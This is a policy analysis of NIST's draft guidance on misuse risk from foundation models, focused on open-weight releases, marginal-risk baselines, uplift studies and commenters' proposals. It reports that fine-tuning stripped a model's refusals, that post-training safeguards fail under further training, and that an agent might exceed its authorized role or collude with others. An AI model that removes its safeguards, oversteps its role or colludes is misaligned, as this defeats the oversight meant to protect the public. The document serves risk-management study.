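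The institute suggested three example attackers who do not work for a state: an organized violent group with some money, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a person or small group with little expertise. For each, the developer considers which obstacles a model might remove. Technical obstacles include a lack of laboratory skill, operational ones include the need for equipment and materials, and motivational ones include the belief that an attack would be too difficult.

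The developer then ranks scenarios by three factors: how severe the harm would be, how much the model adds to what the attacker could already do, and how likely models are to overcome the remaining obstacles. The second factor is marginal risk, assessed for one attacker at a time. A trained scientist in a professional laboratory might gain little from a model that would help a beginner a great deal, so a single average across all attackers could hide the beginner's gain.

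Four kinds of test are common. Automated question sets are inexpensive and can cover many topics. Assistant tasks measure whether a model gives workable guidance on a specific problem, and in expert testing, specialists question the model as an attacker might. The fourth kind, uplift studies, measures what people actually achieve with a model's help, so the institute considered these studies generally more reliable than expert opinion. It recommended using samples large enough to rule out a worrying effect and paying particular attention to the best performers, since a few people who improve a lot may be dangerous even if the average hardly changes. Participants in laboratory studies should have several attempts, because they often improve after the first failure.

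These studies are expensive, so the institute recommended that developers with limited resources compare their model with one that has already been studied this way. If the tested model gave too much help but the new one does significantly worse on related laboratory questions, the developer might conclude that the new model's risk is manageable. This is one of the few specific ways to save money that the draft offers small developers. It works only if somebody has already studied a suitable model and published enough of the results.

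The institute also said that detailed threat profiles are mainly necessary when a model may advance the capabilities "available to malicious actors". An open-weight model could do this without advancing the state of the art, because the closed models it matches may refuse dangerous requests or be limited to customers who have proved their identity. Developers of open-weight models may therefore need these profiles even though most such models trail the best closed ones.

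To choose safeguards, developers sort capabilities into three classes according to their legitimate uses:

| Class | Example | Suggested conditions of access |
|---|---|---|
| Many legitimate uses, some potential for misuse | Bringing together findings from the scientific literature | Basic identity checks and monitoring |
| Important legitimate uses, serious potential for harm | Help with laboratory work | Proof that the user belongs to an institution, and closer monitoring |
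| Very few legitimate uses | Evading the checks that suppliers make on orders | Highly restricted access and continuous monitoring |

A developer can impose these conditions on customers of an API, but not on people who download the weights. In Appendix D, the institute mentioned stolen weights but not published ones. It warned that a thief could retrain a model on the biological data that its developer had filtered out. Anyone who downloads the model could do the same. The institute also wrote that basic API restrictions and user verification can manage many of these risks by keeping out unsophisticated attackers, who would regain access if the weights were published.

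An open-weight developer can still use two of the four approaches that the appendix emphasizes. It can change how the model is trained, with the limits just described, and it can work with suppliers. For instance, companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers' orders. This screening works whichever model an attacker uses, because even an attacker with excellent instructions has to obtain the materials.

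### Appendix E: cyber misuse

The U.S. AI Safety Institute addressed monitoring "regardless of deployment strategy" only in the cyber appendix. It advised developers to watch forums, news reports and security advisories for signs that criminals are using their models or similar ones. Open-weight developers can do this as easily as anyone else. The institute thought the information could help developers update safeguards on models they had already released. For downloaded weights, this would work only if users chose to install the update, so the information is more useful for decisions about the next model.

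Much of the appendix is about estimating damage. The institute identified three ways in which a model can increase cybercrime. Automation lets each attacker attempt more attacks, attainment makes each attempt likelier to succeed, and accessibility brings in people who could not have attacked before. The earlier ransomware calculation included the first two. If the model also enabled five new groups to join the original 20, the total would be

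25 groups × 62.5 attempts × 0.05 × $1 million = about $78.1 million a year,

compared with $40 million without the model. The added damage rises from $22.5 million to $38.1 million. Accessibility is particularly relevant to published weights, because a developer cannot turn the new groups away.

For a rare disaster, such as a self-spreading program that disables hospitals across a country, the institute suggested multiplying the damage by how much a model raises its probability. In an invented example, if the disaster would do $10 billion in damage and the model raised the annual chance from 1% to 1.1%, the model would add $10 million a year in expected damage. A real developer would struggle to tell 1% from 1.1%. The institute recommended combining independent expert estimates and studying past attacks. It also asked developers to publish their methods so that others could challenge the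 assumptions.

The appendix also covers ways to avoid misleading test results. A test on one type of software flaw may reveal little about another, so developers need a range of tasks. They should try out prompts and tools on separate practice tasks before the real test. A model that has not seen a puzzle's solution in training may still find one online during the test. Developers also have to estimate how much users will improve the model's results after release.

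Cyber misuse is hard to guard against because attackers and defenders often ask a model for the same thing. Someone who asks it to find flaws in a program may own the program or plan to attack it. A phishing email can look like an ordinary business message, and an attacker can split a harmful job into harmless-looking requests. Developers who offer a model through an API can look at an account's behaviour over time, but a legitimate security researcher may behave much like a criminal.

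The institute therefore suggested giving verified defenders access first, much as Princeton CITP had proposed. But this head start may not reduce the harm enough before an open release. Suppose the second company in the earlier example gave defenders access before publishing its weights. The 20 groups would still attempt a total of 1,250 attacks a year, up from 1,000. To bring the added damage down from $22.5 million to the $10 million threshold, the defenders' repairs would have to lower the success rate from 5% to 4%, its level before the model existed. To meet the stricter limit of $5 million, the rate would have to fall to 3.6%. The institute warned that organizations are slow to install repairs and that many old systems can no longer receive them.

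### How far the institute met the 2024 criticisms

The AI Alliance said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations. It did not list them, but the claim is credible. The Alliance had asked for a framework for measuring misuse, advice for downstream businesses, a statement that not every model needs secrecy, and ways for users to report problems, and the second draft contains some version of each. Praise also came from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that is not among the supporters of open models. Its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed the supply-chain guidance and said that several changes, including more detail on timelines, matched the group's earlier feedback.

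| Request in 2024 | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Base the guidance on marginal risk | In the scope and Practice 1.3, but not in the definition of misuse risk | Mostly met |
| Clarify that publishing weights is not a failure to prevent theft | New definition, and "if necessary" | Met |
| Describe what other companies should do | Advice for eight groups | Met |
| Help defenders strengthen likely targets | New mitigations and early access for defenders | Met |
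| Give open-weight developers specific advice | Staged release, misuse reports and work with hosts, but nothing on them in Appendix D | Partly met |
| Reduce the burden on small developers | One sentence on size and resources, shared threat profiles and cheaper comparisons | Partly met |
| Recognize that methods are immature | A footnote and more cautious wording | Partly met |
| Weigh the benefits of open weights | Earlier passages removed | Not met |
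| Mark which practices suit open models | No markings | Not met |

The U.S. AI Safety Institute also corrected some smaller problems. It removed "aid deception and obfuscation" from its list of misuses, which should ease ICLE's concern about political parody. It gave "foundation model" and "dual-use foundation model" the same definition, so the shorter term no longer seems to cover harmless models. It did not answer Mozilla's question about whether several small models working together count as one large one.

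SIIA had wanted more practices labelled "aspirational". The institute instead dropped the word and called an objective a "target outcome". It also added that individual recommendations may not suit every case, which the first draft had said only of practices. A company accused of ignoring a recommendation could cite that sentence even if it only wanted to avoid the cost, because the institute asked for a written rationale only from those relying on alternative practices.

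The sentence on size has a similar weakness. The institute accepted that small developers may do things differently, but it did not identify which practices they could leave out or the minimum they should keep. A university laboratory with a potentially dangerous model could read the sentence as permission to skip red-teaming, while a more cautious one with a harmless model might still try to follow all 20 practices.

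Jung's request for markings would have been among the easiest to grant. The institute had already worked out that some practices depend on how a developer releases a model, and markings beside the titles would have taken little space. Without them, an open-weight developer has to find the relevant advice in Practice 6.1, two parts of Appendix B and a paragraph near the end of Appendix E. Even then, the developer would not know what evidence the institute considered enough to justify publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities.

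## The case for stronger guidance, and the second round of comments

The critics of September 2024 wanted the AI Safety Institute to ask less of open-weight developers. AI safety researchers, specialists in biological weapons and civil liberties groups were among the commenters who wanted it to ask more of everyone. Most of these commenters mixed support with criticism, and one group that wanted stricter testing also defended open release. Four organizations that wanted stronger guidance commented on the second draft in March 2025.

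### Thresholds, safety cases and the decision to stop

The most detailed proposals came from Schuett, Williams and colleagues (2024), five researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in Oxford. They agreed that developers should set limits in advance, but thought estimates of harm were too unreliable to determine whether to deploy a model. They preferred to base that decision on capability thresholds, which several leading developers already used.

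They still wanted developers to use risk thresholds, mainly to set the capability thresholds. In the ransomware example, the company would work out how much of a network intrusion a model could complete before the added damage was likely to pass its $10 million limit. It would then test for that level of ability instead of comparing the limit directly with an estimate of $22.5 million.

The second draft dropped risk thresholds, the step in which developers explain why one level of capability is acceptable and another is not. In March 2025 the Center for AI Policy asked the institute to recommend that companies determine unacceptable levels of risk before measuring a model's risk. The order matters because a company that already has its results and a launch date can set the limit just above those results.

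The GovAI researchers also proposed safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Nuclear and aviation companies already use them. A developer could complete every practice in the first draft without explaining why the results, taken together, justified a launch. A safety case would require the developer to make that argument, put it through internal review and state what would invalidate it. The ransomware developer, for example, might state that its argument would no longer hold if someone found a reliable way past its filters.

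To limit the burden on developers, the researchers wanted safety cases only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They estimated that developers had publicly released at least 180 models with tens of billions of parameters, or about 120 excluding narrowly specialized ones. Developers of models below that threshold could use simpler methods, such as fewer and less detailed threat profiles. Unlike Mozilla's suggested size-based tiers, this rule would not exempt a small team with a very capable model.

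The researchers wanted developers to publish as much of each safety case as they safely could. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected to any requirement to publish risk documentation, partly on security grounds. The researchers' proposal largely addresses this objection, since developers would keep proprietary or dangerous details out of the public version and share them only with selected evaluators, regulators or customers.

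The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy organization, raised a different concern in its *Public Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document*. The institute had told developers to "adjust or halt" development if the risk of theft was too high (Practice 3.2), but only to plan to "adjust" their strategy if misuse risk became unacceptable (Practice 2.2). FAS wanted the stronger wording in both places, and a written framework for deciding when a risk had become unmanageable.

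This was a modest request. FAS pointed out that NIST's own AI Risk Management Framework already called for development to stop safely when catastrophic risks are present. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies had also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. The institute nevertheless removed cancellation from its list of deployment options in January 2025.

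### Why an irreversible release needs stronger checks

Schuett and colleagues recognized that open models help researchers, allow outside oversight and spread control more widely. They nonetheless wanted the developers of these models to take three further precautions:

1. consider alternatives to publishing the weights;
2. assess the risks more extensively before publishing a highly capable model;
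3. keep the weights private if the model is more capable than every existing model.

Their reasons were that users can remove the safeguards, the developer cannot exclude particular people such as terrorists, and nobody can undo the release.

The last reason is the strongest, because it concerns what happens when a test is wrong. Any set of tests will sometimes clear a dangerous model. In the earlier example, such a mistake cost about $5.6 million with an API and $67.5 million with published weights. Suppose the company's tests wrongly clear one dangerous model in ten. The expected damage from each dangerous model is then

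0.1 × $5.6 million = $0.56 million through the API, and

0.1 × $67.5 million = $6.75 million through published weights.

The tests would have to miss only one dangerous model in 120 to bring the second figure down to the first. Even with the same risk tolerance for both releases, the company would need much better evidence for the open one. Excessive caution is easier to correct, because the company can publish the weights later. But delay has drawbacks, and the calculation leaves out the benefits of published weights, which also last as long as people use them.

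*Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes a recent version of this argument. It aims to secure openness rather than restrict it, on the grounds that openness can undermine safety when nobody can monitor misuse and respond to it. But it also describes open-weight models catching up with closed ones within a few months, so a developer that waits may gain only a short time to improve defences unless other developers wait too.

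Some arguments that supporters of open release sent to the institute apply to GovAI's letter, though they were written for the same deadline and not in reply to it. In Stanford HAI's *Stanford Response to US AISI RFC* (2024), Stanford scholars asked the institute to affirm that practices such as API monitoring should not discourage open release "absent evidence of marginal risk." TechFreedom (2024) relied on NTIA's finding that the evidence did not justify restrictions.

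The disagreement is mainly about who has to produce the evidence. GovAI's third precaution would have the developer of the world's most capable model keep its weights private even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous, while Stanford's rule would let the developer publish unless somebody had shown this. GovAI's precaution might hold back a model that leads only in harmless skills such as translation. Stanford's rule depends on finding evidence before publication, and NTIA had conceded that proof might arrive only afterward. The third precaution would seldom apply while open models trail closed ones, because it lets a developer publish any model that an existing one already matches. The second precaution would affect many more releases.

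FAS took a middle position. It praised the first draft's "candid discussion" of how sharing weights limits monitoring and response, and proposed that developers release models in stages. The institute added staged release to Appendix B in January 2025, but deleted the passage FAS had praised. FAS also wanted developers to measure a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk. Even if one more dangerous model adds almost no risk, a government would still want to know the total risk.

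The two sides largely agreed that the guidance should account for how open a model is. The GovAI researchers wanted modified practices for open models, and the Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked for guidance suited to both open and closed models. Abbate and Lekas of SIIA suggested using marginal risk to distinguish widely open models from more controlled ones, and TechFreedom had asked for markings to make the same distinction. The second draft did not include these markings, so in March 2025 the Center for AI Policy requested an appendix with examples of deployment strategies at different levels of access and openness.

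### When developers should do the work

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wanted the seven objectives listed in the order a developer would need them. Its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft* proposed starting with assessment before training and ending with analysis after an incident. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked for a roadmap of when to carry out each practice.

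The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit, still found the timing unclear in the second draft. It objected in its *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) that the stages in the draft's lifecycle overlapped and did not have to follow one another, which made it hard to assign a measure to the right moment. It recommended seven narrower stages: data collection and preprocessing, model architecture, training and evaluation, deployment, application, user interaction, and ongoing monitoring and maintenance.

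Mozilla's earlier point about collaborative projects is an objection to any fixed sequence of stages, since such a project can be in several stages at once. The seven stages could still be useful to these projects as a list of tasks, particularly because they separate the original developer's work from what happens when others build applications.

FAS also wanted developers to repeat safety tests throughout development, and the Stanford scholars wanted them to reassess the risks periodically after release, because people keep finding ways to get more capability out of an existing model. The scholars cited a study in which changing only the format of the prompts altered a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. They concluded that developers should treat a test result as a lower bound on what the model can do. IAPS asked for tests of a model both alone and with the tools an attacker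 might connect to it.

This evidence supports GovAI's second precaution, although the Stanford scholars did not want to discourage open release. If tests tend to underestimate a model, a developer about to publish its weights has more reason to leave a wide safety margin.

### Biological risk

Biosecurity specialists commented on the second draft in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). They welcomed Appendix D but thought it left developers with no way to know which safeguards work. They proposed measuring safeguards' effectiveness within uplift studies, by giving groups of participants versions of the model with different levels of protection.

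Suppose, using invented figures, that 10% of beginners complete a harmless laboratory task with only the internet, 30% with a model that has no safeguards, and 12% with the same model after safeguards are added. The safeguards reduce the model's uplift from 20 percentage points to two. An API developer could use this result to support a launch. An open-weight developer would have to plan for the 30% success rate, unless it could show that attackers would fail to remove the safeguards.

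The center also wanted the institute to advise developers against tests that closely resemble making dangerous, transmissible agents. The second draft only noted that organizations typically find safe substitutes valuable. The center feared that developers would feel pressure to prove that a red team had found a real danger, and would run hazardous experiments to do so. Those experiments could cause an accident or leave behind instructions that someone else could misuse.

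The center wanted more attention to accidents, such as a well-meaning researcher following a model's instructions and producing something toxic. Appendix D covers this in one sentence. The center expected such accidents to cause a significant share of the harm because most users have legitimate aims. That is plausible, but accidents are a different problem from the deliberate misuse the guidance addresses, and checking users' identities would do little to prevent them.

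The largest change the center proposed was to widen the guidance's scope to cover the largest and most capable biological AI models. Biological AI models analyse, predict or generate biological sequences, structures or functions, and the center considered them the main source of risk from newly designed pathogens. It wanted the guidance to mark the practices that suit these models poorly. Since non-experts often find them hard to use, it also wanted developers to test whether a general-purpose model could help a beginner operate one. Schuett and colleagues had already suggested in 2024 that parts of the guidance might suit biological design tools, even if these fell outside the executive order's definition.

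### Incident reports and monitoring

Several commenters wanted more information about what happens after a model is released. The Center for Data Innovation asked for a way to report incidents, although the first draft already recommended sending reports to incident databases. The Stanford scholars wanted the institute to endorse adverse event reporting, which would help regulators track new risks. They cited a federal advisory committee's earlier proposal to pilot such a system.

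Others wanted the reports to cover more. The GovAI researchers proposed including near misses, in which a system could have caused harm but did not, and separating safety incidents from security incidents. They also wanted developers to tell the government directly about some risks before release, so that it could, for example, put more resources into cybersecurity before a model with strong hacking skills came out. In 2025 the Center for AI Policy asked for reports of security incidents as well as confirmed misuse, which would cover the theft of model weights even if nobody had yet used them in an attack.

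Incident reporting suits open-weight models better than direct monitoring does, because a victim or the police can report an attack without access to the attacker's computer. Mozilla and the AI Alliance had made similar requests.

The other proposals depend more on the developer's control over the model. IAPS wanted an objective for responding to misuse, separate from the one for collecting information about it. The Institute for Security and Technology proposed a new Practice 6.6, under which developers would study which misuse they had detected, which they had initially missed and why their safeguards had failed, then share the lessons. An open-weight developer could learn from the cases it hears about, but it could not calculate what proportion of misuse it had missed.

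Schuett and colleagues pointed out that misuse of an AI agent might not be visible in its written outputs. They proposed monitoring the effects of the agent's actions and having it identify itself to the services it contacts. The Institute for Security and Technology wanted developers to treat the model itself as a possible insider threat, since a capable agent might exceed its authorized role or collude with others. The institute described research on this as underdeveloped.

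The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties organization, supported monitoring in its March 2025 letter but warned against indiscriminate access to users' conversations. CDT recommended methods that show the developer only anonymized, aggregated prompts. These methods can reveal that a kind of misuse is spreading, but the developer still has to identify the account responsible before suspending it.

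### Outside scrutiny

The Stanford scholars made the strongest case for letting outsiders check a developer's tests. They cited a May 2024 index which found that only three of 14 major developers ran tests for intentional harm that others could reproduce. The first draft called for describing each test in enough detail to reproduce it, but did not define how much detail was enough. The scholars wanted developers to specify the prompts, data and settings, and to release the code where possible.

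They also wanted outsiders to run their own tests, because someone who only repeats the developer's test cannot choose what to look for. Under their version of a safe harbor, developers would define good-faith research, justify any action against a researcher's account and allow an appeal.

CDT mainly wanted independent experts to help write threat profiles and design tests, to join red teams, and to have access to models before deployment. The institute had weakened its advice on independent red teams in the second draft, so CDT's proposals would have restored part of the original advice and extended it. CDT also wanted the experts to include social scientists, since they are often better placed than engineers to study how criminals behave.

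In 2024 CDT wanted a much broader document. With the research institute Data & Society, it argued that leaving out bias and discrimination would be "a significant failure", partly because intimate images made without consent mostly target women and LGBTQ+ people. CDT and Data & Society (2024) also pressed for more transparency about how developers decide which risks are tolerable. By March 2025 CDT accepted that a single document could not cover every type of risk, and asked only that developers keep managing the risks it left out.

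The Center for AI Policy wanted companies to commit not to retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns in good faith. It also asked which documents developers should share beyond their public reports. CDT wanted the institute to explain the purpose of each document, because records for internal use differ from those that help a customer. CDT also suggested that hosting platforms such as Hugging Face set norms for documenting misuse risk, which could especially help users of open-weight models.

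Since the guidance is voluntary, a company could still ignore all of this. The Institute for Security and Technology argued that good risk management benefits companies financially, for instance by preparing them to win government contracts. It cited a report by the consultancy Bain in which organizations with an effective approach to responsible AI doubled the profit impact of their AI work, although well-run companies may be better at both responsible AI and profiting from AI. FAS thought voluntary guidance could not replace regulation.

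### Positions on released weights

| Commenter | Year | Position on released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Schuett and colleagues | 2024 | Consider alternatives, assess risks more extensively, and withhold the weights of models more capable than any other |
| Federation of American Scientists | 2024 | Be frank about the loss of control, and release models in stages |
| Stanford HAI | 2024 | Do not discourage open release without evidence of marginal risk |
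| Center for Data Innovation | 2024 | Tailor the guidance to open and closed models |
| CDT and Data & Society | 2024 | Tell businesses that safeguards may fail once somebody adapts a model |
| IAPS | 2024 | None in its published summary |
| Center for AI Policy | 2024 | None in its executive summary |
| Center for AI Policy | 2025 | Add examples of deployment at different levels of openness |
| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | 2025 | None |
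| Institute for Security and Technology | 2025 | None |
| CDT | 2025 | None on whether to release weights |

In the same month as its letter on the second draft, CDT (2025) asked the government to use the planned AI Action Plan to promote an open AI ecosystem and continued work by NIST on voluntary standards. CDT's lack of a position therefore does not imply that it opposes open models.

CDT called the second draft "a marked improvement" and praised it for better guidance on weighing a model's benefits against its risks. The praise for that guidance is hard to reconcile with the text, because the institute had removed its earlier advice on weighing benefits when setting thresholds.

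It is much less clear whether supporters of open release thought the revision was sufficient. The AI Alliance, which credited NIST with adopting many of its ideas, did not say on its website whether it wanted further changes. Web searches turn up no second-round letter from Mozilla, TechFreedom or the other groups that criticized the first draft on behalf of open developers. The official docket, NIST-2025-0001, may contain letters that these groups did not publish elsewhere, so the lack of published objections is not evidence that they were satisfied.

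## Where the positions conflict and what the evidence shows

Commenters on the two drafts disagreed about what baseline to use for marginal risk, whether developers' work before release can make up for losing control of a model afterwards, and whether voluntary guidance has any practical force. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 provide evidence on baselines and safeguards. Evidence on the guidance's force would have to come from laws, contracts, court records and company documents.

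### What to compare a new model with

In the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute told developers to measure marginal risk against the tools attackers already have, "such as existing models or other digital tools." It did not explain how to treat a closed model that could help a criminal but usually refuses. A developer that wants to publish its weights has a reason to count everything such a model can do, because this makes its own model look less dangerous by comparison. A more cautious developer would count only what criminals can get from it despite the refusals. The Federation of American Scientists wanted developers to report absolute risk as well, which is closer to a comparison with no AI.

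The ransomware example, in which all the figures are invented, shows how much this matters. As before, the 20 groups do $62.5 million of damage a year once they have the new model's weights. Suppose they would do $30 million without any AI, $40 million with existing open-weight models, and $55 million if they also had unrestricted use of the best closed models. If the closed models' safeguards prevent three quarters of that last $15 million increase, the closed models add only $3.75 million of damage, for a total of $43.75 million.

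| Baseline | Damage a year without the new model | Marginal risk of the new model | Within the $10 million threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $30 million | $32.5 million | No |
| Existing open-weight models | $40 million | $22.5 million | No |
| All existing models, with partly effective safeguards on closed ones | $43.75 million | $18.75 million | No |
| All existing models, with no effective safeguards | $55 million | $7.5 million | Yes |

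The company could publish the weights only if it assumed that criminals already had unrestricted use of closed models. The third row is the best guide for a decision about a single release because it describes what the groups could actually do if the company kept the weights private. The comparison with no AI measures how much harm AI does in total, which matters more to governments and network defenders.

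In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's researchers compared a version of gpt-oss that they had trained for dangerous biology tasks with three open-weight models and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, as an upper limit on what an attacker could get by evading its safeguards. This corresponds to the last row of the table, so it is the most favourable comparison for an open release.

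The specially trained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the rest. It generally scored higher than the other open-weight models. In tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's R1-0528 with web browsing. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little to what people could do with open models, but would not advance the frontier.

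The researchers did not give the rival open models the same special training, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. Princeton CITP had warned about this kind of unequal comparison. Here, the overstatement made the release look riskier than it was, which strengthens the conclusion that the added risk was small.

### How small increments add up

Suppose that five developers publish open-weight models one after another, and each model adds $8 million a year to the damage that was possible with the previous one. Each developer stays within the $10 million threshold, but together they raise the possible damage from $40 million to $80 million a year, an increase of four times the threshold.

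OpenAI's researchers warned about this in their study and advised developers to consider absolute risk too, in case a series of releases gradually reached a dangerous level. Developers could do so by keeping the baseline fixed at $40 million. The first release would then add $8 million and pass, but the second would fail because it would bring the total increase to $16 million.

This would stop the accumulation, but the second developer could fairly object that withholding its model would prevent only $8 million of damage a year, because the first model is already available. The first developer would also have used up most of the allowance just by publishing earlier. Somebody would have to divide a limit on the total among developers, and guidance addressed to individual companies cannot do that.

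A related argument is that a developer can count only six months of added damage if it expects a rival to publish an equally capable model by then. That would be $11.25 million, instead of the $67.5 million that its weights would cause over three years. The reasoning is sound if the rival does publish. But if the rival justifies its own release in the same way, neither company takes responsibility for the other $56.25 million.

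### How far open-weight models trail on cyber tasks

The argument about timing depends on how soon open models catch up with the frontier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, puts the delay on cyber tasks at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months the institute measured through most of 2025.

The institute tested two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in two ways. It first gave them five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

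The second kind of test was a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 computers. The attack had 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released less than seven months before it. V4-Pro did worse than a weaker closed model that was seven months older.

Price also affects how many criminals can use a model. At advertised prices, a full-length run of the network test cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model in the comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. A group could make about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra runs would help with steps the model completes only occasionally, but not with steps it can't do at all.

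The estimate has several limits. The simulated networks had no defenders, so the results overstate what the models could do against a well-protected company. But UK AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, and thought it had probably underestimated them slightly. The network results come from only a few scenarios, and when a model stalled, the testers couldn't tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

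Closed models also improved sharply in April 2026, and the institute did not claim that open models would catch up with those improvements equally fast. A later test suggests they had not yet caught up. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the UK institute and CAISI jointly found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but far behind the leading US models. They measured that gap in test scores, which do not convert directly into months of lag.

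These findings support both sides of the dispute about baselines. Closed models had already reached GLM-5.2's level of cyber capability, but it was the most capable open model yet and gave that capability to people whom no company could monitor or exclude. The delay between closed and open models is useful mainly because it gives defenders who can use the best closed models a few months to repair their systems.

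### A biology trial with no AI as the baseline

The best evidence on what AI adds to ordinary tools comes from a laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study tested whether language models help beginners carry out the kind of work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials and dividing the work into separate tasks.

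The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Participants worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with unlimited attempts at each task. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

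| Result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among those who attended nearly all sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

The difference between the groups in the main result, completion of the three core tasks, was well within what chance could produce. The models seemed to help with growing cells, where the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also succeeded at this task more often, but that difference was statistically significant only among people who attended regularly. In most tasks, the AI group got further through the steps, even when its members did not finish. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells is more useful than reading instructions.

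The trial may have missed a real benefit from the models. Hong and colleagues planned it expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled the data afterwards, they estimated that AI made completing the core tasks 1.32 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.69 to 2.35. Since 6.6% of the internet group finished, that range implies a completion rate of about 4.5% to 15.5% with AI. A developer could not use this result to rule out a worrying effect, and the second draft recommended that uplift studies be large enough to do so.

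The trial differed from a real attack in other ways. The laboratory was already equipped, so participants did not have to buy materials or avoid attention, and nobody had to combine the tasks into a complete project. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. The models tested are now more than a year old. The researchers warned against treating the results as a worst-case estimate.

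The trial measured the combined effect of all the leading models, which matters for the dispute about baselines. A new open-weight model would add only part of that effect for someone who could already use the others. If 153 people were too few to measure the whole effect precisely, no developer could expect to measure its own model's small share in a trial of the same size.

A larger trial could settle much of the factual disagreement. It would need at least four groups: one with the internet alone, one that also had existing open models, one that also had closed models with their normal safeguards, and one with the new model. The results would show the marginal risk under each baseline. Until then, developers could publish their test scores against several baselines and put equal effort into getting the best from each model. Neither approach would settle the policy questions of how much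 total risk is acceptable and which developer should hold back when the total gets too high.

### Testing the worst case before release

Open-weight developers cannot watch for misuse and then correct a mistake, so their case for release depends on testing beforehand how dangerous a model could become in an attacker's hands, or on building in safeguards that attackers cannot easily undo. GovAI's researchers doubted that these measures were enough for the most capable models and wanted developers to keep those models' weights private.

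The gpt-oss study is the most thorough public example of such testing by a large developer. The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, specialized data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, and who could retrain the model extensively but not build one as good from scratch. They then played the attacker's role, using OpenAI's own training methods.

Further training reduced the model's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without harming its general abilities. A developer should therefore assume that refusal training gives no protection against a capable attacker, and base its decision on what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. The biology results were reassuring mainly because the model was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

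In cybersecurity, special training made little difference. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures were general ones, such as wasting time on slow commands or stopping too early. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level hacking puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching for flaws in a copy of some software could make that many attempts unnoticed, but one attacking a live system probably could not.

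This is good evidence about gpt-oss in August 2025, but weaker evidence about what people will be able to do with the model later. The researchers acknowledged that their training data was limited and their supporting software simple, and that an attacker might improve on both. OpenAI can repeat the tests when better tools appear, but it cannot change the copies people have downloaded.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that it is still unclear how to estimate a model's worst-case behaviour rigorously when attackers can modify the model. Tse and colleagues would start dangerous-capability tests at a lower level of ability than for closed models. They would also consider where people will use the model, who might attack, what the model enables attackers to do and how well society could cope. These steps make the decision more cautious but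 don't make the worst-case estimate more accurate.

### Safeguards that survive modification

Safeguards added after a model's main training have a poor record. In the studies that the *Singapore Consensus* reviews, the best methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge resisted only several hundred steps of further training, each a small adjustment to the model's weights.

Filtering the training data has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch that differed only in their training data. They trained one on the full dataset and the others on versions with most of the text related to biological threats removed. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of warning words, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training.

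The filtered models did much worse on questions related to biological threats, and on one version of the test they did no better than chance. Their general abilities did not noticeably decline. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material, using up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models that relied on safeguards added later.

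When the researchers retrained the models on harmless encyclopedia text, the filtered models still lacked knowledge of the dangerous topics, but the safeguards added after training quickly stopped working. Without filtering, a legitimate user, such as a hospital adapting an open-weight model to its records, could weaken the model's protections by accident.

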